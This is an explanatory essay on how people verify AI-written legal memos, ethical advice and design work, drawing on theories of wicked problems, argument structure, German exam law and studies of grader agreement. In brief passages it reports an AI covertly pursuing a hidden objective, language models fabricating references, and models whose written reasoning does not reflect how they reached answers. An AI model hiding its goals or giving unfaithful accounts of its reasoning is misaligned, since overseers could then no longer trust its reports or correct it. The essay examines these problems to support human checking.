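# Human verification of AI-generated work where no single answer is right: law, ethics and design

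## What is a wicked domain, and what can be verified in one?

People now use large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and generate more of it, to draft legal memos, advise on moral dilemmas and lay out app screens. Verifying the result means checking its facts, its judgements and the support for its claims to find out whether it is fit to rely on. The person who does this is the evaluator.

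Wicked domains are fields whose problems have no agreed formulation, no answer key and poor feedback on whether a solution was good. Law, ethics and design are full of such problems. Checking a sum or a program that sorts a list is fairly routine because there is an answer key, but there is none for a memo on whether a client should settle a lawsuit. Two good lawyers may give opposite advice, and the client who settles never learns what a trial would have brought.

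That definition combines two ideas that happen to share the word "wicked", one from planning theory about problems and one from psychology about feedback.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, described wicked problems in planning in their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as puzzles in mathematics or chess, and listed ten properties of wicked problems, four of which matter most for checking work.

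A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people disagree about what the problem is and each description suggests a different remedy. It also has no stopping rule like checkmate in chess, so a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out and calls the result good enough. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false. Nobody can test a solution immediately or conclusively, because its consequences continue for years.

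An evaluator runs into each of these. They can't say whether a memo answers the question without first deciding what the question was, and there is always another authority they could read before calling the check complete.

*The wicked problem of AI and assessment* (Corbin, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete case. It reports interviews with 20 people in charge of subjects at a large Australian university about redesigning assessments now that students have generative AI. One teacher wanted to prepare students for workplaces that already use the technology, a reason to bring it into the course, while another saw students finishing their degrees knowing nothing, a reason to keep it out. A third let students choose whether to submit with AI or without it, and marked each group by its own criteria. This suited the teaching aims better but amounted to running two assessments. "How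 do we actually tell? You can't", one teacher answered when asked how to know whether a redesign had worked.

Corbin and colleagues conclude that the problem has all ten properties, but their method weakens that conclusion somewhat. They recruited teachers who were likely to think there was a problem, and sorted the answers into Rittel and Webber's ten categories without testing whether another scheme fitted better. The interviews illustrate the properties well, but they are weaker evidence that wicked problems form a real and separate class.

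Turnbull and Hoppe's *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019) rejects the concept of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds. Critics have objected in particular to the assumption that wicked and tame problems are fundamentally different in kind. Alford and Head's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017) is milder. According to a summary by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, it argues that problems differ in the form and degree of their wickedness, and that treating them all alike leads to one-size-fits-all remedies. This view seems more useful for an evaluator. The question of when a filing deadline expires is close to tame and the question of whether to settle is not, but an evaluator can check a memo on either without a sharp line between tame and wicked problems.

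In *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, Lynch, Ashley and their co-authors, who work on teaching software, call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. A term is open-textured if no definition settles its boundaries in advance, as with "reasonable care" in law. A lawyer who advises on reasonable care must first say what it means on the facts of the case, then apply it. An evaluator has to check both steps, and the first is easy to miss because it often looks like description.

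Corbin and colleagues say that a wicked problem can still have more and less valuable ways forward. Alford and Head propose progress or better management, rather than a solution, as the realistic standard. For a single piece of work, the corresponding standard is a defensible answer, one that a competent practitioner could support with adequate reasons even if others would answer differently.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

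The psychologist Robin Hogarth also used "wicked" in 2001, to describe conditions under which people learn. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgements that led to them. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), the education writer David Didau relays one of Hogarth's examples of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist gets prompt and accurate feedback on her forecasts.

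Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked domain involves a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. He had a reputation for detecting typhoid fever before other signs appeared by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands were carrying the infection from one patient to the next.

Whether a patient has typhoid is a tame question in Rittel and Webber's sense, because everyone agrees on what it means and the answer is yes or no. Yet the physician's feedback was wicked in Hogarth's sense, since every new case seemed to confirm a worthless method. People can therefore learn the wrong method from experience even when a question has a correct answer.

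Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. In their running example, a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, so she never sees how the others would have performed. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, their results improve for reasons unrelated to the test, and the test looks better than it is. More years of hiring need not help, because the new data still leave out the applicants she rejected.

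A senior lawyer who reviews memos is plausibly in a similar position. She sees what happened when clients followed the advice but not what would have happened had they ignored it, and many memos never face an opponent who would expose their weak points. This is an inference from the framework, not a finding about lawyers. Hogarth and colleagues hold that a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition. If they and this inference are right, long experience of reviewing memos is not enough to make a reviewer's instinct about them trustworthy.

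Their remedy is to deliberately build kind environments. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched simulated outcomes of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. The remedy depends on having a true outcome to simulate. It would have worked for the typhoid physician, who could have compared his forecasts with the fate of patients he had not touched. It is much less clear what to simulate for someone who advises on whether to tell a dying parent the truth. The two kinds of wickedness compound each other here because the feedback is poor and there is no agreed answer from which to build better feedback.

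### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A wicked domain still contains plenty of tasks with one right answer. A lawyer weighing a settlement, for example, also has to add up the damages correctly. It therefore helps to classify tasks as well as domains.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that the AI researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which are two ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

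A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to check. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about a narrower class that they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These are tasks without clear evaluation criteria "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A larger panel of evaluators would average out random errors, but if the evaluators all lean the same way, adding more of them only makes the panel more confident in the mistake.

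The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They corrected the error because later work could expose it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction is less effective in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

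The paper's argument may apply only partly to law, ethics and design. It is not based on an experiment, and it concerns alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Calling human judgement "flawed" presupposes a standard to measure it against. Alignment has one, at least in principle, because an AI system either is or is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective, even if nobody can yet observe which. There may be no such fact about whether a screen layout strikes the right balance between simplicity and control. Where qualified people simply disagree, it is unclear what a systematic flaw would be.

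A weaker version of the idea transfers more easily. Bowkis and colleagues propose research on tasks that are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for anyone else. Checking AI advice about a lease is such a task, whether or not legal questions have ultimate answers, because a housing lawyer would notice an omission that a tenant would miss. So the difficulty of supervising a task depends partly on who evaluates it.

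Mathematics is a useful test of that claim because its answers are not in dispute. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an analysis of AI in university mathematics, separates problems that have an easy, bounded check from problems that do not. A student can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, which takes less effort than solving the equation. A proof has no comparable check. A student who can recite the formal ε–δ definition from calculus but cannot use it may also struggle to tell whether an AI-written argument uses it properly. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, since experts agree on what counts as a proof, but checking the proof takes this student nearly as much competence as writing it. The crispness of a task therefore does not determine how hard it is for a given person to check the work.

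### Three layers of verification

Some checks on a piece of work usually take little effort, while others take much more. They can be roughly divided into three layers, though this is a convenience and not an established taxonomy. At the factual layer, the evaluator checks whatever can be looked up or measured. At the support layer, the evaluator reads the sources and checks whether they support the claims based on them. At the judgement layer, the evaluator considers whether the author weighed the considerations soundly, including any that the text leaves out. An evaluator could question each of the three invented sentences below at every layer.

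| Sentence in the work | Facts | Support | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo: "An appeal court let a tenant withhold rent over a broken boiler, so our client can safely stop paying." | Does the ruling exist, and does it still stand? | Does a ruling about a boiler extend to this client's damp walls? | Is the chance of winning worth the risk of eviction? |
| Ethical advice: "Surveys find that most patients want to know their prognosis, so you should tell your mother." | Do the surveys exist and report that result? | Does a finding about most patients show what this patient wants? | How much should her likely wish count against the distress it may cause her? |
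| Note on a screen design: "The 'delete account' button is small and grey because the style guide plays down destructive actions." | Does the guide contain that rule, and is the grey legible? | Did the rule's authors mean it to cover closing an account? | Is preventing accidental deletion worth making it harder to leave? |

Bounded checks are most common at the factual layer. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a study of design education, students compared AI-generated diagrams and site descriptions with what they had seen on site visits, and several groups found plausible material that did not match the place. A visit can settle whether a path runs where the diagram puts it, but it can only inform a judgment about whether the path should run there.

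People can do a lot of factual checking without getting better at the rest of verification. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that 91.6% of the university students surveyed endorsed verifying AI output, but that they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student, after finding fabricated references, began asking for links and confirming that each paper existed. Another accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law and later concluded that judging such answers depended on understanding the field. The survey figures are self-reported, so the students' habits are probably worse than the figures suggest. The tax law example is more informative because checking links would not obviously have caught the mistake.

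Comparing chatbots has a similar limit. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users verify AI-generated legal advice, describes people who put the same matter to ChatGPT and Gemini to make them "argue with each other", as one user put it. If the two systems disagree about a deadline, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because systems trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes. In about 30 posts, 19.6% of the sample, users then asked other Reddit users about the AI's answer. This adds human judgement, but its quality depends on the competence of the people who reply.

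An evaluator who looks up every citation in a legal memo and finds them all genuine still knows little about whether the advice is sound. This check covers only what the memo includes, and the memo's worst fault may be omitting a contrary ruling.

A piece of work can also be misleading when every part of it is true. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe. The papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a far weaker one if they all rest on the same unproven assumption, even if no individual paper contains a mistake. Similarly, a legal memo might cite six decisions that all follow one doubtful precedent. Even if every citation is real and every decision is described accurately, saying that six authorities agree would badly overstate the support for the memo's position.

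A memo that passes a citation check may be only slightly more likely to give sound advice than one that hasn't been checked. Suppose that half of all memos give sound advice, and that 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones pass the check. A memo that passes then has about a 51% chance of being sound, up from 50%. One that fails has about a 33% chance, so a fabricated case is still a good reason to distrust a memo. These numbers are made up, but a pass is weak evidence whenever most bad advice cites real sources, and it becomes weaker if AI systems stop inventing references without getting better at weighing them.

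## When several answers are defensible, what must justification and critique show?

A lawyer who has confirmed every citation in an AI-written memo still has to judge its advice. Some people doubt that anyone can check the advice, because they think that law, ethics and design have no single right answers and therefore no wrong ones. In their view, an evaluator who rejects the advice merely prefers her own opinion.

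A question without exactly one right answer may have none or several, and even if it has several, other answers can still be wrong. For example, when a teacher asks for a prime number, 7 and 31 are both correct and 9 is wrong.

A standard can rule out some answers without identifying a single best one, even if "good advice", unlike "prime", has no definition. If a memo recommends suing because it puts the filing deadline a year too late, readers can recognise it as bad advice without defining good advice.

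A more radical sceptic holds that all value judgements are subjective. In *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, a blog post about teaching Rittel and Webber's paper, Levine points out that if this were true, it would not matter what people did, and they could leave their decisions to a computer or roll a die. Levine answers that it certainly does matter, but that will not persuade anyone who already holds the view. It seems better to grant the premise. Even if a client's aims are only tastes, advice can still undermine them. A tenant who wants above all to stay in her flat gets bad advice from a memo that risks eviction for a small cut in rent.

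### Right answers, open texture and plural values

Competent people give different answers to the same question, and philosophers explain this in different ways. The explanation affects what an evaluator should look for.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. He often cited *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889, in which a grandson had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused the grandson the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. In "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin imagined a judge named Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability and looks for the principles that best fit and justify the existing law. Real judges fall short of this and disagree, but Dworkin argued that there can still be a right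 answer, since a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

If Dworkin is right, several answers are defensible only because evaluators know too little. On his view, one of them is almost certainly better in law, so an evaluator who dismisses a dispute as a matter of taste has stopped looking too early.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a different view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules have a core of settled meaning and an open-textured margin. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, and neither the wording nor the facts settle the question. A judge then has to choose, which Hart called discretion. An evaluator who follows Hart asks whether a question falls in the core or the margin. A memo that presents a marginal question as settled is wrong about the law, even if a good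 lawyer could have made the same recommendation. When a question is marginal, the evaluator should look for reasons beyond the wording, such as the rule's purpose and the likely consequences of each reading.

Dworkin objected that judges in hard cases argue about what the law already requires, rather than talking as if they were inventing it. Many judgments do read this way, but judges could talk like this and still be choosing.

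In ethics, value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin hold that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that no common unit measures them all. For example, someone talking to a seriously ill patient may have to give up some honesty to be kind, or some kindness to be honest. An evaluator who accepts this view should expect a good justification to include what would be lost by following the recommendation. Advice that presents a painful choice as having no downside has probably left something out.

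On all of these accounts, some answers are wrong. Hercules rejects most of the arguments he considers, the core of Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covers cars, and a pluralist can condemn an act that serves none of the values at stake. An evaluator can therefore reject many wrong answers without choosing between the accounts. The choice matters more when she has to say which of several acceptable answers is best.

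### The defensible set

Checking the judgement in a piece of work means asking whether the answer is defensible and, if it is, how it compares with the other defensible answers.

An evaluator may be able to reject an answer without considering any alternative, because a single decisive flaw can make it indefensible. To rank an answer, though, she needs to see the alternatives at about the same level of detail.

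An answer is defensible if there are good reasons for it, and a head count of practitioners is only evidence of that. A head count would have endorsed the aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists accepted, and it also excludes minority views that have good arguments behind them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, describes a Thai study in which three examiners disagreed about how to mark bar-exam essays on a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was also defensible.

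Two options can be hard to rank because neither is better and yet they are not equal, a problem the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have each discussed. Suppose a woman asks whether to move home and care for her father or to keep her job and pay for a carer, and neither option seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose her employer offers a week of extra leave if she moves. Moving is slightly better than it was, but it may still not be better than staying. In that case, the options were not equal to begin with.

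Other philosophers disagree. John Broome has argued that such comparisons are vague, and one could also hold that the woman doesn't know which option is better. An evaluator can seldom tell these possibilities apart in practice. Whichever is true, scoring each piece of advice out of 100 would suggest an ordering that nobody has established. The evaluator can still report that both options are better than leaving the father without care, that moving is better for the relationship, and that staying is better for the woman's income. The reasons may support only this incomplete ranking.

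### Answer latitude in German examinations

German courts have worked with something close to these two questions since 1991. When a law student challenges a failing grade, a court has to decide whether the examiner was wrong about an answer on which lawyers disagree.

Rozek (2023) recounts in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that before 1991, Germany's Federal Administrative Court mostly let examiners decide what was right or wrong, as long as they stayed within the range of scholarly debate. It recognised no general rule against marking a correct answer wrong. A candidate could win a challenge only if the examiner's error was so glaring that the grade was wholly untenable.

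The Federal Constitutional Court ended this practice in two decisions on 17 April 1991. Because these exams control entry to a profession, they restrict the constitutional freedom of occupation, so the court gave candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. Where a question leaves room for different views, an examiner may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

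Courts and examiners now divide the work of assessing exam answers. A court decides whether the candidate's answer to a question of law was correct or at least defensible, with the help of experts if necessary. The examiner decides how difficult the task was, how persuasive the arguments were and how heavily a gap in knowledge should count. Roughly, the court decides whether an answer is among the defensible ones, and the examiner decides how good it is. According to Nagl, the candidate's latitude to choose among defensible answers keeps the answer from being marked wrong but doesn't guarantee a particular mark. A defensible solution with weak arguments can therefore still earn fewer points than a stronger one.

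According to Rozek, the ranking is left to examiners to ensure equal treatment. Examiners mark each script against their experience of many comparable ones. A court that hears one candidate's complaint would have to invent its own scale, and would then hold that candidate to a different standard from everyone else. An evaluator who sees a single AI-written memo is in the court's position. She may be able to say that the advice is defensible, but she has little basis for saying how good it is until she has read other memos on similar questions.

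Whether a solution is defensible overlaps with how well the candidate argued it. Consistent argument is one of the conditions for the latitude, which courts enforce, but Rozek also lists consistency of reasoning among the matters for the examiner to judge. A court therefore cannot decide whether a solution is defensible without forming some view of how well it was argued. The same overlap would arise in any scheme that tried to separate the two questions completely.

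Some exam formats avoid the issue. Guidance from DH.NRW, a network of universities in North Rhine-Westphalia, requires that no more than one option in a single-choice question be defensible. Examiners can meet this requirement because they write the options, but a client's problem may have several defensible answers.

German law also limits how often examiners can count one mistake. A follow-on error is a later step that can be criticised only because of the candidate's earlier decision. According to Nagl, an examiner who penalises it again counts the same error twice, which a Braunschweig court ruled impermissible in 2018. A Lüneburg court added in 2024 that examiners may judge how much a follow-on error still weighs.

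To make Nagl's abstract example concrete, suppose question A is whether a claim is still in time, and question B is how much the claim is worth, which matters only if it is in time. A candidate who defensibly concludes that the claim is too late never reaches B, and should neither gain nor lose points for leaving it out, unless the task asks for an opinion on B anyway. A candidate who wrongly concludes that the claim is too late has made one mistake, and the examiner should judge what follows against the candidate's own decision. But a new mistake in answering B, such as adding up the losses incorrectly, counts separately.

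After accepting several answers as defensible, an examiner still has to decide how many marks each is worth. Suppose A carries four points and B six, and a candidate's lawful answer addresses only A. Marking it out of ten penalises the candidate, while marking it out of four gives full credit for much less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a separate rule to make totals comparable.

This rule needs adjusting for AI-written work. An exam measures a candidate's ability, so a single misunderstanding should count once, even if it spoils several paragraphs. But a client relies on the whole memo, and if it gets the deadline wrong, everything after that may be useless to her. An evaluator should count the mistake once when judging how competent the work is, but trace all its consequences when deciding whether anyone can rely on the result.

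Exam candidates also have a right to the essential grounds for their grade, though not to a comment on every point. According to IHK's *digitale Prüfungspraxis* (2022), a newsletter for examiners in vocational exams, the reasons must show which facts and standards the examiners applied. If a candidate objects, the examiners must reconsider the grade, and they may not switch to new standards or add arbitrary reasons. In *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019), a ruling on oral exams, the Federal Administrative Court held that examiners who had already explained a grade in writing still had to reconsider it.

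These rules for how examiners should behave provide a way to contest a judgement without pretending that the question has one answer. They do not establish that grades are accurate, and different examiners still give the same script quite different marks.

### The parts of a justification

A long justification can still leave out the step that matters. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, which makes such gaps easier to find. Here are the six parts for the invented memo about a tenant with damp walls.

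| Part | What it does | In the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The client may stop paying rent. |
| Grounds | Give the facts it rests on | Damp has made a bedroom unusable, and the landlord has ignored two letters. |
| Warrant | Links the facts to the conclusion | A tenant may withhold rent while a landlord leaves a serious defect unrepaired. |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | An appeal court allowed this over a broken boiler. |
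| Qualifier | Gives the strength of the claim | "Probably", because no court has ruled on damp. |
| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | Unless the tenant caused the damp, or the lease forbids withholding rent. |

People often leave the warrant, the principle linking the grounds to the conclusion, unstated. For example, "A court let a tenant withhold rent over a boiler, so our client can safely stop paying" goes straight from a ruling to a conclusion. Writing the warrant down makes it easier to ask whether "a serious defect" covers both boilers and damp. A justification needs at least the grounds and the warrant, because without the warrant a reader has no reason to move from the facts to the conclusion.

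Toulmin thought that arguments in different fields share this form but differ in what can serve as backing. Lawyers can cite statutes and rulings. A designer who claims that people overlook small grey buttons can point to user tests. Backing is harder to provide in ethics. The principle that a competent adult should be the first to hear her own prognosis may need support from a further principle about autonomy, and someone who rejects the first may well reject the second.

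The model handles one line of argument at a time, whereas choosing between settling and suing involves weighing several. It also tests only the form of an argument, so a language model can fill in all six rows fluently with a ruling that does not exist and an exception that does not matter. A missing part is therefore stronger evidence of a bad argument than a full set is of a good one.

### What a critique must establish

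A useful critique identifies a particular step in the argument, shows that it is false, unsupported or missing, and shows what changes as a result. "This memo is too aggressive" may be true, but the memo's author cannot act on it. An evaluator might instead write that the boiler ruling depended on a heating statute that does not cover damp. The backing therefore does not support the warrant, so the memo has no authority for its central claim and its author should not write "probably".

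This critique does not prove that the tenant has to pay. The philosopher John Pollock, in work that includes "Defeasible Reasoning" (1987), distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the stated grounds support it. His example is an object that looks red. If a reliable person says it is really white, that rebuts the belief that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts the belief. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

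The point about the heating statute undercuts the memo's argument. A later decision in which a court evicted a tenant for withholding rent over damp would rebut its conclusion. An evaluator who confuses the two may tell the client that she has to pay, when all she has found is that this memo gives no good reason for thinking otherwise. The memo's author can make the opposite mistake and dismiss an undercutting critique because the conclusion happens to be correct. (Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a broader term than Pollock's, since an exception to a warrant can defeat an argument in either way.)

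Undercutting is especially valuable where there is no answer key, because a critic can see that a ground does not support a conclusion without knowing the right answer. She still needs some knowledge of the subject, since someone who has never read the heating statute will not notice the problem.

Omissions are harder to locate than errors because no sentence contains them, but the critic can still say where the missing consideration belongs. If the memo never mentions that arrears could lead to eviction, the gap is in the step from "the client may withhold rent" to "the client should withhold rent". Filling that gap might reverse the recommendation even if every existing sentence is correct.

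A critique has to show what its objection changes, because this separates a flaw from a preference. An evaluator who says of a legal memo, "I would have advised her to settle," may only be naming another defensible answer. To make this a critique, the evaluator has to show that the memo leaves something out, or that its recommendation conflicts with the client's aims as the memo describes them. In design, "I would put the button on the left" has the same weakness until someone explains who will fail to find it on the right.

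A real flaw can also not change which option is better. If the memo overstates the chance of winning at trial, but the client would still do better to sue at the lower figure, the evaluator should correct the figure and keep the advice to sue. If every available option carries the same risk, that risk is no reason to prefer one over another, though pointing it out may still help a client who has to prepare for it.

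### Explanations and partial verification

AI systems can produce many justifications, so it matters whether these help people judge the answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld are interested in complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

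In their clearest example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, when an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, the highlighted praise may look convincing even if the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlights may accurately describe how the system reached its answer without revealing that the answer is wrong.

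Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also come from mazes, quizzes and other questions with definite answers. Measuring whether people and AI do better together requires an answer key, so the evidence cannot directly support the claim for legal strategy or ethics.

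Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on groups. In an intellective task, such as a mathematical puzzle, one member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest. This requires a shared system of concepts, enough information, listeners who can recognise a correct solution, and a solver with the ability, motivation and time to show it. In a judgmental task, no demonstrably correct answer exists, and the group succeeds by reaching consensus. Fok and Weld class predicting whether a defendant will reoffend as judgmental. That seems wrong, or at least too quick, because we can usually find out later whether the defendant reoffended, however hard it was to predict. But no later event can settle whether the court should have released him.

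Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and say that an explanation can help simply by making a check easier. In their example of a perfect check, Avery classifies images correctly 80% of the time and uses an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but she can verify its answers perfectly. She accepts the right ones and does the rest herself, so she reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Their arithmetic can be extended to imperfect checks. If she wrongly accepted 5% of the AI's mistakes, her score would fall to about 78%, below the 80% she would get alone. If the AI were right 70% of the time, she could accept half of its mistakes and still reach 82%. These results assume that she never rejects a correct answer and that the AI's mistakes fall on problems of ordinary difficulty for her.

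So the value of a partial check depends heavily on how good the AI is to begin with, and nobody has a reliable figure for that in a wicked domain. Fok and Weld recommend judging a person's reliance on AI by whether she could expect it to outperform her, not by how the case turned out. This is sensible, but the expectation needs a basis, such as a track record, and poor feedback makes one hard to build in settlement advice.

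Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples illustrates the difference between membership and ranking. A maze has three exits, and the AI says which is nearest. A path to that exit proves that it is reachable, but not that it is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. By analogy, a memo that argues only for settling may let an evaluator confirm that settling is defensible, but to judge whether it is the best option, she also needs the cases for going to trial and for waiting. Those cases must be strong versions of the alternatives, because weak ones could make settling wrongly look best, just as a roundabout path to the second exit could make the first wrongly look nearest.

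Explanations are often better at exposing a bad answer than at confirming a good one. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, which should worry any radiologist. They give two reasons why explanations expose errors less often than one might hope. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which the person may then reject. In a milder legal version of the second problem, an evaluator finds that an argument for settling is hopeless. She should reject that argument, but check whether there is a better one for settling before she tells the client to sue.

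Citation checks are also partial, because they don't show how the AI weighed its sources. In the position paper *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems write out their reasoning patterns as structured records, with claims, evidence and limits of scope, so that people can inspect and endorse them. Such records might make the warrants easier to find, but someone would still have to judge whether the warrants are good.

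It also matters more whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI actually reached its answer, when verification is only partial. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, because if the path through the maze is valid, it makes no difference how the AI found it. This is convincing when the check is complete. But when an evaluator can check only part of a memo, she takes the rest on trust, and an explanation that omits the real reasons for the recommendation gives her a poor idea of where to look. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning language models write out often does not reflect how they reached their answers.

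A narrower version of Fok and Weld's claim therefore seems to hold in wicked domains. An explanation helps when it makes indefensible answers easier to rule out, and it helps people rank answers when it sets out serious alternatives. An explanation that does neither may do harm, because studies Fok and Weld review found that merely seeing an explanation can make people trust an AI more, whatever its quality.

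### Standing

Suppose an AI-written memo recommends settling and passes every check in this section. Its facts are right, its warrants hold, and it compares the alternatives fairly. The client still has to decide whether to settle, and she may refuse.

She has the right to refuse because the claim is hers. When the reasons leave several options open, something else has to settle the choice. In many settings, that is a person with standing, meaning the right to decide the matter and the duty to answer for the decision. Standing matters even if Dworkin is correct and the legal question has one right answer. A client who wants a case to be over may settle it even if she would probably win, and no argument about the law gives her lawyer the right to make that choice.

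Having the authority to settle a question does not make someone's answer good. Hart illustrated this with the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final during play but who can still misapply the rule for what counts as a goal. If the rule were that a goal is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game. A partner's signature on a memo may likewise settle what the firm advises without making the advice more defensible.

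Separating advice from decisions is therefore useful. Anyone can offer an argument, and its merits do not depend on whether a lawyer, a friend or a language model wrote it. But someone needs standing to act on that argument in a way that binds or affects other people. Rittel and Webber's last property of wicked problems is that planners have no right to be wrong, because other people live with the consequences and often cannot reverse them.

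Levine lists legitimacy as a separate source of difficulty in wicked problems, alongside missing knowledge and conflicting values. He reports that the answers he got from ChatGPT and Claude both implied that AI should not settle such problems because it lacks the right to. He recognises that these answers are weak evidence because they reflect the developers' choices. He compares AI to a social institution such as a market or a body of law, and expects that it could produce answers to wicked problems if developers allowed it. He worries that people will accept such answers because they are instant and cheap, and will stop making the decisions themselves, which he considers valuable in itself.

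One could object that people already leave many decisions to institutions they do not control, and are often better off for it. If an AI's recommendations were reliably better than a tired official's, insisting on the official could leave the people affected much worse off. This objection is persuasive when there is some way to tell that the recommendations are better. Otherwise, the case for keeping an accountable person is stronger, because people need someone to complain to when new facts emerge.

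According to Nagl, German examination law requires the examiner to personally read and evaluate each script, and no other body may reconsider the grade in the examiner's place. In a 2023 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else's decision draws strongly on it. Nagl infers that an examiner who simply adopts an AI's grade risks making an automated decision, even though the grade carries the examiner's name.

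Being answerable also requires some continuity in the reasons given. A chatbot asked to defend last month's memo will readily produce reasons, but they may not be the ones on which the recommendation was originally based. German examiners are not allowed to defend a grade by substituting new reasons in this way. Likewise, a lawyer should be able to state, when she adopts the memo, which grounds she relies on and what would change her mind, so that a client who returns with a new fact can find out whether it matters.

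## How far do qualified evaluators agree, and what does agreement show?

A lawyer may want a second opinion before taking responsibility for an AI-written memo. If a colleague also thinks the advice is sound, how much that should reassure the lawyer depends on how often lawyers agree about such work, and why. Much of the evidence comes from law schools, where researchers have asked many examiners to grade the same essays.

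### Agreement among law examiners

The oldest figures Nagl collects come from Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968). Sixteen US law schools used the same one-hour essay question in their contract law finals, and the professor at each school sent in five answers. Every professor then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors, who worked without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, and the mean of all 17 grades had a reliability of .96.

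Reliability is how consistently evaluators score the same work. These figures are intraclass correlations, which give the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

ICC = variance between scripts / (variance between scripts + variance from graders and chance)

The figure would be 1 if the professors all gave each essay the same grade, and about 0 if the grades had nothing to do with the essays. A figure of .58 means that 58% of the variation in individual grades comes from the essays, and the rest comes from who graded them and from chance.

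Two German studies had similar results. In one, 15 or 16 examiners graded each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners, using a model solution but no scheme for allotting points. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale, where four points is a pass. In the other, three reviewers graded 45 case solutions blind, 15 of them written by AI models, and a single reviewer's grades had a reliability of .63.

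A gap of 6.47 points between the highest and lowest grades overstates how much two examiners typically disagree, because the gap widens as more examiners grade the same script. If the grades for a script follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 grades lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation would then be just under two points, and two examiners picked at random would differ by about two points on average, which is still enough to determine whether a borderline candidate passes.

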